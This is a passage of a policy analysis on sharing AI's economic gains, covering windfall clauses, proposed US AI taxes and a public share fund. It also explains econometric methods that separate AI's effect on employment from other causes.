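Bova and colleagues also conclude that firms would rarely want to back out after learning who was ahead. That is convincing when the lead is narrow. When the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be fully safe without a clause, and the clause only costs it money. In their main example, two capabilities drawn between 0 and 2 are at least 0.5 apart 56% of the time. So in more than half of those races, the firm about to win would prefer to be free of its promise, and only the law would make it comply.

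The pledges that work in the model are also much larger than those in the illustrative schedule, under which a company earning $2 trillion would give away 7.8% of its profit. In the two-firm example, pledging that share raises the leader's safety only from 0.40 to 0.42. A clause meant to slow a race would need far higher rates, which a company would find harder to accept.

### If the chief executive controls the money

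The model assumes that every firm values the donations equally, whoever wins. Critics of the clause doubt this. In an ordinary company, the profits belong to the investors, including pension and index funds, and the chief executive personally receives a small part. If the clause sends up to half of the top slice of profits to good causes and management chooses the causes, the chief executive gains control of a fortune. The chief executive could not spend it on personal luxuries but could use it to advance political and charitable aims. Rival executives who despise those aims would have more reason to win the race, and any of them who held the winner's shares would see part of their returns go to its causes.

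To test this objection in the two-firm example, suppose the winner values its chosen causes as highly as its own profit, while the loser's dislike of those causes is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the winner's profits. If firms pledge half the prize, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. The leader's safety drops from 0.40 to 0.31, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 69%. The objection is correct when firms would rather see a rival get rich than spend the money on its chosen causes.

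Supporters can reply that in all three sketches by O'Keefe and colleagues the money goes to an outside body. But the same paper also suggests giving companies some influence over the spending to win their agreement, which would bring the problem back. Having the company's board supervise the donations would help little where the founders control the board. Letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings would dilute the chief executive's power, but shareholders who already give to charity could cut their other gifts. The best answer is to fix the recipients in advance and make them the same for every company. Then it matters less which company wins, as it must for the clause to make the race safer.

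Investors may also prefer companies that have not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern and suggest paying the distributor in shares that rank behind those of new investors. Without that ranking, paying in shares changes little, because a company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling $1 billion of new shares. The ranking protects new investors at the expense of the distributor and existing shareholders. Under the illustrative schedule, though, a company that signs would owe at most 0.9% of its profit until it earns more than $1.28 trillion.

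### What AI companies have promised so far

In 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, set up a company to raise money and capped what investors could earn from it. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold after 15 years.

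Suppose investors had put in $1 billion under a cap of 100 times their investment. They would keep the first $100 billion of returns, and the nonprofit would get the rest. A 26% stake gives the nonprofit more than the cap would if total returns stay below about $135 billion, and less if they go higher. At $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $900 billion under the cap, compared with $260 billion from the stake, before any extra shares. OpenAI's nonprofit therefore gained a surer share of ordinary success but gave up most of its claim on extreme success, the case a windfall clause covers.

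Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledges apply only to the founders' own wealth, so they raise no question about directors' duties, but they don't cover other shareholders' profits. If the seven together owned a tenth of the company, their pledges would cover 8% of it. That share would be $160 billion of a $2 trillion profit, close to what the illustrative schedule would require, and $16 billion of a $200 billion profit, more than 20 times what the schedule would require. The founders could give the shares away and keep their majority of the votes, so they would still control the company after giving up most of their financial stake in it.

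None of these arrangements is a windfall clause, because none obliges a company to pay an outside body a share of profit that rises as profit grows. OpenAI's caps came closest, but they were removed without a vote by the people who were supposed to benefit. The company, its nonprofit and its investors could rewrite the terms among themselves, subject to review by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The clause that O'Keefe and colleagues describe would be more binding, because the distributor would be a party to the contract and the company could not change the terms without the distributor's consent.

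## The case for taxes and public stakes in AI companies

A windfall clause binds only the companies that sign it, and it raises little until their profits are enormous. Congress can charge all AI companies, whether or not they agree, and can do so even when their profits are ordinary. Several members proposed such charges in 2026.

One argument for taxes and public stakes in AI companies concerns the government's budget. The United States taxes income from capital less than income from work, so if AI moves income from workers to owners, revenue grows more slowly than the economy. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) considered a scenario in which AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth and all the extra income goes to well-off owners of capital. After 30 years, federal debt would be lower than current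 projections by 49% of a year's national output, compared with 94% if well-paid workers shared the extra income. The gap arises because the economists put the tax on AI's capital income at about 15%, against roughly 26% on the overall income of well-off households. This argument depends on who receives the income, which tax returns largely show, so no one has to trace a layoff to AI.

### Casar's tax on AI use

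Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) on 6 August 2026. It would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to foundation models, the large general-purpose AI systems that other companies build products on. Casar argues in The American Prospect that it is practical to tax tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes, because companies already count them to bill their largest customers.

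According to PRIA's bill summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, each company would pay the larger of 2% of the market value of the tokens its models processed and 3% of what it received for AI services, including some dealings with related companies. If a company processed $10 billion worth of tokens, gave most of them away inside a free search engine, and earned $4 billion from the rest, it would pay $200 million, because 3% of its revenue would be only $120 million.

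These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or lower, and both increase when it is higher. Companies would owe the tax even at full employment, although the headline of Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), an article in Fortune, continues "if the technology causes mass unemployment". Nobody would measure AI's part in any rise in unemployment. The bill uses an official rate called U-4, which counts the unemployed and people who have given up looking because they think there is no work for them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts them all alike, whether they lost a job to software, a tariff or a bankruptcy. The bill would also give the bureau $20 million a year to study AI's effects on work, but the tax rates would not depend on its findings.

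A new Work Protection Administration would spend the revenue on grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits that hire people for full-time work in fields such as child care and housing. PRIA lists rules on the hours, health cover and leave these jobs must offer, but it lists no test of why the people hired were out of work.

Cause does matter in one case, when a company runs an open-weight model. Anybody can download such a model and run it without paying the developer, which leaves no sale to tax. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the company running the model would owe the tax only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. If the support centre had installed a free model and cut 80 jobs while demand was falling, tax officials would have to decide whether the model had reduced its payroll. That is easier than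 dividing the 80 jobs between causes, because one job replaced by the model would be enough for the tax to apply. A centre that would have closed anyway could still argue that the model had saved it nothing.

### Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes three new taxes on the largest technology companies: on revenue from digital advertising, on AI use (measured by the data that models generate) and on the "excess profits" of AI firms. Congress would start the AI Horizon Fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. When Roll Call asked, Kelly's office gave no estimate of how much the taxes would raise. The advertising tax would also apply to revenue that has little to do with AI.

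The fund would pay for help to small businesses and for service programmes that lead to jobs relying on human judgment and physical presence. It would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks. A call handler on $42,000 a year could collect $15,750, compared with at most $3,300 in Florida now. The Reverend Al Sharpton, whose endorsement appears in Sen. Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), writes that AI companies have "an obligation to the workers that technology displaces". But the higher benefits would go to anyone who qualifies for unemployment insurance, including the warehouse packer whose employer lost its orders.

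### Sanders, Altman and a public fund of AI shares

In June, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a fund that would hold AI companies' stock on the public's behalf, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*. OpenAI had already proposed a "Public Wealth Fund," and Sanders quotes that proposal in his bill. Supporting some public ownership does not mean agreeing to give up half the company, and OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether it supported public ownership.

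The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), proposed by Sanders, would levy a half stake in any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, so the existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Companies with other lines of business would first have to split off the AI part.

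Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's market value on direct payments and on needs such as health care and housing. Sanders expects a fund of $7 trillion, so 5% would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. Nobody would have to show a loss to receive a payment. Sanders argues for the fund without relying on job losses. The bill's findings describe AI as a public resource because developers built it from books, songs, computer code and conversations that other people created.

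The money would be hard to extract. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would have to come mostly from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Many AI companies pay no dividends because they are spending everything they can on data centres.

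The bill also requires a company to match any shares it issues later with free shares for the fund, although press reports call the levy a one-time tax. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, and sells new shares to raise $10 billion. After the matching issue, the company is worth $110 billion. The fund owns $55 billion of that and the new investors own $10 billion, which leaves the original private owners with $45 billion instead of $50 billion. They would avoid this loss if the company paid for the same expansion out of profits, because the fund would bear half the cost and receive half the return. The levy would therefore be hardest on young companies that need outside money, since established ones could finance themselves.

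Dynan and colleagues point out that taxing profits already gives a government an implicit stake in every business. Sanders would add control by having seven commissioners vote the fund's shares and place representatives on company boards. They would promote worker welfare, public safety and fair competition, even if this hurt the company's finances. A vote to sell less job-replacing software might protect some workers, but it would also shrink everybody's dividend. The commissioners would have no vote at companies that only buy AI, such as the support centre.

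### Amodei's essay

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that proposes no tax rates or draft law. He recommends wage insurance, tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, and better tracking of job displacement. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour on a large scale, he thinks the government will probably have to support the incomes of much of the workforce. It could do so with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which he would finance by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains.

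The framework that accompanies the essay, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, matches responses to three levels of unemployment: about 5%, 10%, and an unprecedented level. It proposes new taxes and public shareholdings only at the third. Unemployment was 4.3% when Anthropic published the framework. A company that would have to pay these taxes has an interest in postponing them, though its uncertainty about the extreme case is also reasonable. A basic income of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, according to Dynan and colleagues, and Sanders's $350 billion would cover about 7% of it.

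| Proposal | Charge | What sets it off | Who receives the money | Proof that AI caused a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue | Applies at any unemployment rate; rates rise above 5% | Public and nonprofit employers that create jobs | Only where a company runs an open-weight model |
| Kelly | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits | No unemployment trigger | Training and business programmes, and people on unemployment benefits | None |
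| Sanders | Half of each company's shares | More than $200 million a year in AI receipts | Everyone in the United States | None |
| Amodei | Taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains | Large and lasting displacement by AI | Much of the workforce | For the country, not for each person |

None of the three bills had become law by December 2026. Sanders's went to the Senate Finance Committee in June. Casar's went to two House committees in August and gained a third co-sponsor, Ro Khanna. Kelly's bill started with no co-sponsors. All three lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Voters may be keener than legislators. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reports a poll of 1,690 American adults in which 69% favoured the transfer of shares.

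### Who would really pay

The company that sends the money to the Treasury may not be the one that ends up poorer. In a competitive market, buyers bear roughly this share of a small tax:

$$\frac{\varepsilon_s}{\varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_d}$$

Here *ε<sub>s</sub>* and *ε<sub>d</sub>* are the percentages by which sellers and buyers change the quantity they trade when the price moves by 1%. The side that changes its quantity less pays more of the tax.

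The support centre bought its software for $300,000, so Casar's 3% tax would be $9,000. If buyers respond to price twice as strongly as sellers, the centre bears $3,000 and the developer $6,000. Competition would lead the centre to pass its share on to its million customers, at about a third of a cent each. That conflicts with Casar's promise to make AI billionaires pay, but a tax can at least reach the customers, who gained most from the software and whom no worker could sue.

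At 3%, however, the tax would collect $180 for each of the 50 displaced workers, who lost $20,000 each. It would not save their jobs, because the centre would still be almost $2 million better off with the software. The rate would have to be 333% to collect the full $1 million they lost from this sale. Even then, if the developer passed on the whole tax, the centre would pay $1.3 million and customers would keep half of their savings.

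The same rate would also end some uses that replace nobody. Suppose a hospital pays $300,000 for AI that reads scans faster, and this saves it $400,000 without any dismissals. The hospital would keep the software at a 3% rate but cancel it at 333%. Tokens measure how much a model processes, not whether it replaces anyone. A short exchange that settles a refund may do a clerk's work, while a chemist may use a thousand times as many tokens on a problem that no employee was working on. Casar would exclude some research and nonprofit uses, which would help a chemist at a university but not necessarily one at a drug company.

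A tax on excess profits does less damage. Suppose the developer's software cost $200,000 to supply, including a normal return for its investors, and the developer chose the $300,000 price because it was the most profitable. A 30% tax on the $100,000 difference takes $30,000, but $300,000 is still the most profitable price, so the developer has no reason to charge the hospital more. Like a windfall clause, though, the tax raises nothing if competition has already passed the gains to customers. The normal return on a technology this new is also hard to define, and a tax that cut into that return would discourage investment.

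The share levy would fall on whoever owned the companies when investors began to expect it, including pension funds and staff paid in stock, because people who bought later would pay a lower price.

### A charge on layoffs

A charge on each layoff would directly affect a company's decision to cut jobs, which a token tax barely influences. If the support centre owed $20,000 for every job it cut because of AI, it would pay $1 million for 50 jobs, the same amount those workers lost, and customers would still gain $1 million. The hospital would owe nothing. But an official would first have to establish that AI caused all 50 cuts, and the centre's lawyers would argue that AI alone would have led to only 20.

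Charging for every layoff would avoid that argument. It would also cost the centre $1.6 million in a year when it was losing customers, and employers who expect to pay for layoffs hire more cautiously. The economists Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole nonetheless argued in 2008 that, in the simplest case, employers should pay a layoff tax equal to the benefits their former staff receive. Neither version of the tax would apply to a company that grew by using software instead of hiring, or to clients who stopped commissioning an illustrator.

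Congress could make workers cheaper to employ instead of making software more expensive. Payroll taxes on the centre's 50 jobs, which pay $42,000 each, come to more than $300,000 a year, so a $9,000 token tax does little to offset the tax advantage of automating. Dynan and colleagues estimate that abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15%. They warn that large cuts would undermine Social Security and Medicare, which Americans regard as benefits they have earned by contributing.

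### Taxing AI or taxing capital

Many tax specialists would rather not single out AI. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* found this view across the political spectrum. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution expect a specific AI tax to slow adoption without raising enough to matter much for the national debt, and suggest reforming how capital is taxed in general. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants to tax capital gains as they build up or when heirs receive them. The Tax Foundation would tax the profits that AI investments produce and still let companies deduct the cost of data centres immediately.

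A general tax on capital doesn't require a definition of AI. Sanders's bill does, and the AI models it covers are those trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year. A developer could train a model just below the threshold. Electricity use is easier to measure. Representative Andrea Salinas would charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. At that rate, repaying Kelly's $30 billion would take 17 years. Data centres can also move abroad, and the support centre's software would work just as well if it ran in Canada.

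The general tax also takes money from landlords and bakeries that gained nothing from AI. It suits the budget argument best, because falling wage income causes the same budget shortfall whatever the reason for the fall. Slowing the replacement of workers, Casar's other aim, requires a charge that makes replacing them more expensive.

### What should trigger the payments

Suppose a fund pays $500 a month to every unemployed American once a trigger is met. The labour force is about 170 million, so each percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people. A rate trigger starts payments when unemployment stays above 5.5% for two quarters. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported that Senator Brian Schatz was drafting a bill with that threshold. An AI trigger starts payments when AI has added at least one percentage point to the unemployment rate.

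If high interest rates pushed unemployment from 4.3% to 6.3% and AI played no part, the unemployment-rate trigger would pay 10.7 million people a total of about $5.4 billion a month, and the AI trigger would pay nothing. The unemployed would need the money either way, but AI companies would object to paying for aid in a recession they did not cause. They could object to Casar's bill for the same reason, because an ordinary recession would raise its tax rates on tokens and AI revenue.

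Suppose instead that AI and weak demand together raise unemployment by the same two points. AI alone would have added 0.6 points and weak demand alone 0.8. The rate trigger pays as before. To apply the AI trigger, officials first have to decide how much of the rise to attribute to AI.

| Way of counting | Points of unemployment due to AI | AI trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What AI would have done alone | 0.6 | Not met |
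| Shapley value | 0.9 | Not met |
| But-for effect | 1.2 | Met |

The $5.4 billion a month now depends on a formula. Companies that finance the fund would argue for the first row and unions for the last, and both could also hire economists to dispute the 0.6 and the 0.8. Congress could write the formula into the law and limit appeals to the courts, but the estimates would still arrive months late, and new data would change them. The ordinary unemployment rate comes out every month, and no company can plausibly argue in court that it is the wrong number.

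Some of the data needed for an AI trigger may become available. Osmonbekov describes a bipartisan bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, that would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor. Employers would be the obvious source of that information, but an employer who expects a tax to follow has a reason to attribute layoffs to other causes.

Anthropic suggests avoiding the need to estimate AI's share by treating high unemployment as the strongest warning sign when it rises alongside economic growth. Output falls in most recessions, so a trigger that also required growth would not go off during the worst of them. It would, however, go off wrongly during the recovery. The American economy began growing again in mid-2009, but unemployment took about six years to return to 5%, for reasons unrelated to AI.

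Any trigger that relies on unemployment can also miss people whom AI has harmed. In the scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider most disruptive, the unemployment rate rises by two points while the share of people working or looking for work falls by four points. Many of those who lose out have stopped looking, so the unemployment rate doesn't count them. Even U-4 leaves out a 60-year-old call handler who retires early, so the loss would not change Casar's tax rate.

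## How statistics try to separate AI from other causes

A payment that starts once AI has raised the unemployment rate by one percentage point requires an estimate of how much of the unemployment AI caused. Nobody can observe this year's economy without AI, so economists rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compare how jobs near the top and bottom of the ranking have fared since AI tools spread.

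### Scoring how exposed a job is

An AI exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or already does. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by a team led from OpenAI. Using the US government's list of tasks for each occupation, human judges and GPT-4 assessed whether a language model would at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. In the usual version, a task counts as 1 if a chatbot alone would save that much time, 0.5 if the saving would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. If a call handler's job has ten tasks, of which three score 1, four score 0.5 and three score 0, its exposure is (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5.

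That score doesn't mean half of all call handlers will lose their jobs, because AI might make each handler quicker and cheaper, and companies might then offer more support. The scores also describe what a model could do in early 2023, measured against an American list of tasks. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) complain in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy papers keep relying on them for questions the scores can't be used to answer, such as which workers need protection.

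The scores also depend on which AI model assigns them. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three newer models the same instructions and tasks, and the average exposure score differed 3.6-fold between models. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models rate 1,100 combinations of task and occupation, then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each task was to their job. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model, so an aid scheme with that cutoff could cover almost nobody or more than a third of the workforce.

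The nine models agreed much more closely on the order of the jobs. The correlations between their rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Every model placed elementary construction jobs near the bottom and information technology professionals near the top. Henseke and colleagues therefore use each job's rank, not its raw score. Ranks are enough to test whether more exposed jobs did worse than less exposed ones, but not to estimate how many jobs are at risk.

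Other researchers count the tasks people actually bring to an AI assistant. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between the standard scores and Anthropic's record of how people use its Claude models, across 756 occupations. Because the users of one assistant are not a fair sample of all workers, *Who Uses AI?* (2026) repeats the same estimate of AI's effect on employment with each platform's scores in turn, so any difference between the results comes from the choice of scores.

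A job's exposure can also change as employers adapt. Wang, Wei and Wang (*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, 2026) scored more than nine million American job adverts individually. Average exposure fell after mid-2023. About half of the fall came from employers advertising fewer exposed jobs, and about 40% from employers changing the tasks within jobs they still advertised. If the support centre gives all simple calls to software, the remaining handlers' jobs become less exposed because of AI. A score fixed in 2023 would miss this change, but it has the advantage that AI's later effects cannot alter it.

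### Difference-in-differences

With a score for each occupation, researchers can use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. The usual equation is

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + b\,(E_i \times A_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

- *Y<sub>it</sub>* is the outcome, here the number of jobs in occupation *i* in period *t*.
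- *α<sub>i</sub>* is the occupation effect, which covers everything permanent about an occupation, such as its size.
- *γ<sub>t</sub>* is the period effect, which covers everything that moves all occupations by the same amount in a period.
- *E<sub>i</sub>* is exposure, here 1 for exposed occupations and 0 for the others.
- *A<sub>t</sub>* is 0 before AI tools spread and 1 after.
- *b* is the extra change in exposed occupations after AI tools spread.
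- *ε<sub>it</sub>* is the error, meaning whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Suppose exposed occupations go from 100 jobs to 94 while the others go from 100 to 97. *E* is 0 for the others, so their loss of 3 is the period effect. The exposed occupations lost 3 more, so *b* is −3. Researchers do this for hundreds of occupations and report a margin of error. If they use exposure scores instead of 1 and 0, *b* becomes the effect of going from no exposure to full exposure. With scores of 0.6 and 0.1 for the two groups, the same gap of 3 would give a *b* of −6.

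The estimate of −3 includes the effect of anything that hit exposed jobs harder than other jobs after the starting date. If interest rates rose in the same period, and exposed jobs lose 2 more than other jobs whenever that happens, AI's part is only −1. To separate the two effects, researchers add a term for sensitivity to interest rates, built in the same way as the term for AI. This works only if some occupations are sensitive to AI or to interest rates but not to both.

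| Jobs afterwards (100 before) | Not sensitive to interest rates | Sensitive to interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed to AI | 97 | 95 |
| Exposed to AI | 96 | 94 |

Here, exposure to AI reduces employment by one job in either column, and sensitivity to interest rates reduces it by two in either row. If the groups with 95 and 96 jobs did not exist, the researchers would know only that the two effects add up to a loss of three jobs, and any split between them would fit the data equally well.

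In the United States, interest rates seem easier to separate from AI than some other causes. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the two overlap. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, found that occupations more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to them and barely exposed to AI. The paper's measure of sensitivity is coarse and does not separate young workers from older ones.

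The table also assumes that the two effects add up, but at the support centre AI and the fall in demand together cut 30 more jobs than the sum of what each would have cut alone. Suppose a researcher compares this centre, which lost 80 jobs, with a similar one that had the same fall in demand but no AI and lost 30. The estimate is −50, which is AI's but-for effect in a slump. The same comparison between two centres whose demand had held up, only one of which used AI, would give −20. A careful estimate therefore describes AI's effect under the conditions of its own period and may not carry over to another. Calculating the Shapley share of 35 requires both figures.

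### Parallel trends

Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that the exposed and unexposed groups would have changed by the same amount if AI had not arrived. Nobody can test this directly, because it concerns something that did not happen. Researchers instead check whether the groups moved together before AI arrived, usually by estimating the gap between them in each earlier year or month.

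If exposed occupations had already been losing one job a year relative to the others, that trend alone would have produced a gap of −3 jobs within three years of AI's arrival. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the start of the deterioration to early 2022 and warns against treating ChatGPT's release as a clean experiment.

Similar trends before AI arrived are weak evidence that the groups being compared would have kept following similar trends without it. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026), a study of whether ChatGPT raised students' marks, repeats this caution from the econometrician Jonathan Roth. Noisy data can easily hide a real difference in trends, and data from earlier years can't reveal a new shock that arrives at the same time as AI.

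The study's answer is to replace the single estimate with a range, using a method Roth developed with Ashesh Rambachan. If the gap between the groups never moved by more than 1 in any period before AI, a researcher might allow for a disturbance of up to 1 afterwards. An estimate of −3 then becomes a range from −4 to −2. If the disturbance could have been three times as large, the range runs from −6 to 0, so AI might have had no effect. Readers can then debate how large the rival cause could plausibly have been.

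### Closer comparisons

Researchers can make the groups more alike by comparing people who work for the same firm in the same month. They give every firm its own period effect, which removes anything that hits the whole firm equally, such as a lost client or higher borrowing costs. If a company cuts 10% of its call handlers and 4% of its cleaners in one month, only the 6-point difference can count towards AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this comparison for young American workers, the decline in exposed jobs became significant only in 2024, which suggests that other causes explain at least part of the earlier fall. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, adds that such results now depend more on how the calculation is set up.

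The comparison can also remove job losses that AI caused. Suppose a support centre chooses not to use AI, loses clients to a cheaper automated rival, and cuts its handlers and cleaners by 10% each. The estimate for that firm is zero because both groups shrank equally, although AI caused all the job losses.

Other researchers look at when each firm adopted AI instead of what its workers could use it for. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, searched job adverts for "GenAI integrators", people hired to build generative AI into a firm's work. They treated firms that advertised such posts as adopters and used the résumés of 65 million American workers to track junior and senior staff. They then compared the gap between junior and senior job changes at adopters with the same gap at other firms, which removes the effect of any trouble that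 hit a firm's junior and senior staff equally. For example, if adopters lose 10% of junior staff and 2% of senior staff, while other firms lose 5% and 3%, the estimate is (−10 + 2) − (−5 + 3) = −6 percentage points.

This design uses evidence that a firm is installing AI, which is better than guessing what AI could do. But firms choose whether and when to adopt AI, and one that is already losing money may do so to save costs. Its layoffs would then follow the installation even if the software replaced nobody. The adverts also miss firms that buy finished software from a developer, so the support centre would probably count as a non-adopter. Its 80 lost jobs would make the adopters look better by comparison.

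When no single group has a history similar to the exposed group's, researchers can build a synthetic comparison group from several others. They weight those groups so that their combined history matches the exposed group's.

| Jobs | Two years before AI | One year before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupation | 100 | 102 | 101 |
| Occupation A | 100 | 101 | 102 |
| Occupation B | 100 | 105 | 110 |
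| Mixture of 75% A and 25% B | 100 | 102 | 104 |

A plain average of A and B gains 3 jobs in the last period, while the exposed occupation loses 1, so the estimate is −4 jobs. The mixture gains 2, so the estimate is −3. The estimates differ because B had been growing quickly for years and the plain average gave it too much weight.

The estimated effect of AI can depend heavily on the comparison group. In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) first used difference-in-differences and estimated that exposure to AI raised American unemployment by 1.2 percentage points. But the exposed and comparison groups had not been moving in parallel beforehand. With synthetic comparison groups, built to match the exposed group's past, the estimate fell to 0.2 points, while the estimate for earnings hardly changed. Even this method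 cannot separate AI's effect from that of another shock that begins after the matching period and hits mainly exposed jobs.

### National shocks and local industries

Shift-share designs compare places instead of occupations. They became prominent through *The China Syndrome*, a 2013 study by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson of how Chinese imports affected 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Nobody records which town an import harms, so they took the national growth of Chinese imports in each industry and shared it out according to where the industry's workers were. A town full of furniture factories received a large shock and a university town a small one. In its simplest form, the shock to place *i* is

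$$B_i = \sum_j s_{ij}\, g_j$$

where *s<sub>ij</sub>* is industry *j*'s share of jobs in the place before the shock, and *g<sub>j</sub>* is the size of the national shock to that industry.

American imports from China might also have grown because American demand was changing. To account for this, Autor, Dorn and Hanson used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to predict import growth in each American industry. They estimated that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points.

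The same formula works for AI. Suppose the national shock is 10 for customer support and 2 for shops. A town with 30% of its jobs in support and the rest in shops has a shock of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. A town with 5% in support has a shock of 2.4. If employment falls by one point more in the first town, each unit of the shock lowers employment by half a point.

AI is a harder case than trade for two reasons. First, customs officers recorded the imports, but researchers usually estimate the size of the AI shock from exposure scores, so disagreements among raters affect the result. Yin and colleagues found that county-level estimates went from a significant loss to an insignificant gain when a different model scored exposure. Second, other national shocks also affect towns through their mix of industries. If companies move support work abroad while they are installing AI, the town with 30%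 of its jobs in support is hit harder by both.

### Relative and total effects

Every design described so far measures how much worse one group did than another. That gap can differ from the total number of jobs AI has destroyed, because AI can also affect the comparison group. Workers who leave exposed occupations may take jobs in the comparison occupations, or they may spend less and so reduce employment there. The table shows three ways AI could have produced the same gap of −3 between two groups of 100 jobs.

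| What AI did | Exposed group | Comparison group | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut exposed jobs only | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Moved jobs between the groups | −1.5 | +1.5 | −3 | 0 |
| Cut exposed jobs and reduced spending everywhere | −5 | −2 | −3 | −7 |

Data on the gap cannot show which row is true. The period effect in the equation includes anything AI does to all occupations alike, along with recessions and everything else that affects them all.

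Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group elsewhere. Between November 2022 and June 2026, it fell by about 11% while the comparison group grew by about 10%, which put it at 0.89/1.10, or 81%, of the level it would have reached by keeping pace. Even if AI explained the whole gap, it would be wrong to say that AI had destroyed 19% of these jobs, because part of the gap comes from growth elsewhere, and some of that growth may be young people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs.

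Researchers have to assume something about the comparison group to turn a gap between groups into a total effect. Autor, Dorn and Hanson attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment to Chinese imports by assuming that the imports had reduced the number of manufacturing jobs, rather than just moving them from some places to others. A fund with an AI trigger would need a similar assumption.

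### Three other shocks in Beijing

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, try to separate AI's effect on wages from several other causes at once. Their data were about five million job adverts from 2018 to 2024. They used five AI models to score each occupation's exposure to AI, then gave each neighbourhood a score based on the jobs advertised there in 2018. ChatGPT could not have affected that mix of jobs, because it was released four years later. They then compared advertised wages in 1,383 neighbourhoods before and after the end of 2022.

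Wages fell by about 13% (−0.140 in logarithms) for each standard deviation of exposure. A standard deviation measures how far neighbourhoods typically lie from the average. But Beijing was also recovering from Covid-19 in these years, the property market was falling, and the government had tightened its regulation of technology companies from 2021. For each of these shocks, He and colleagues calculated the share of a neighbourhood's 2018 adverts that came from the industries it hit, such as software for the regulation and construction for the property slump. They added these shares to the equation in the same way as exposure.

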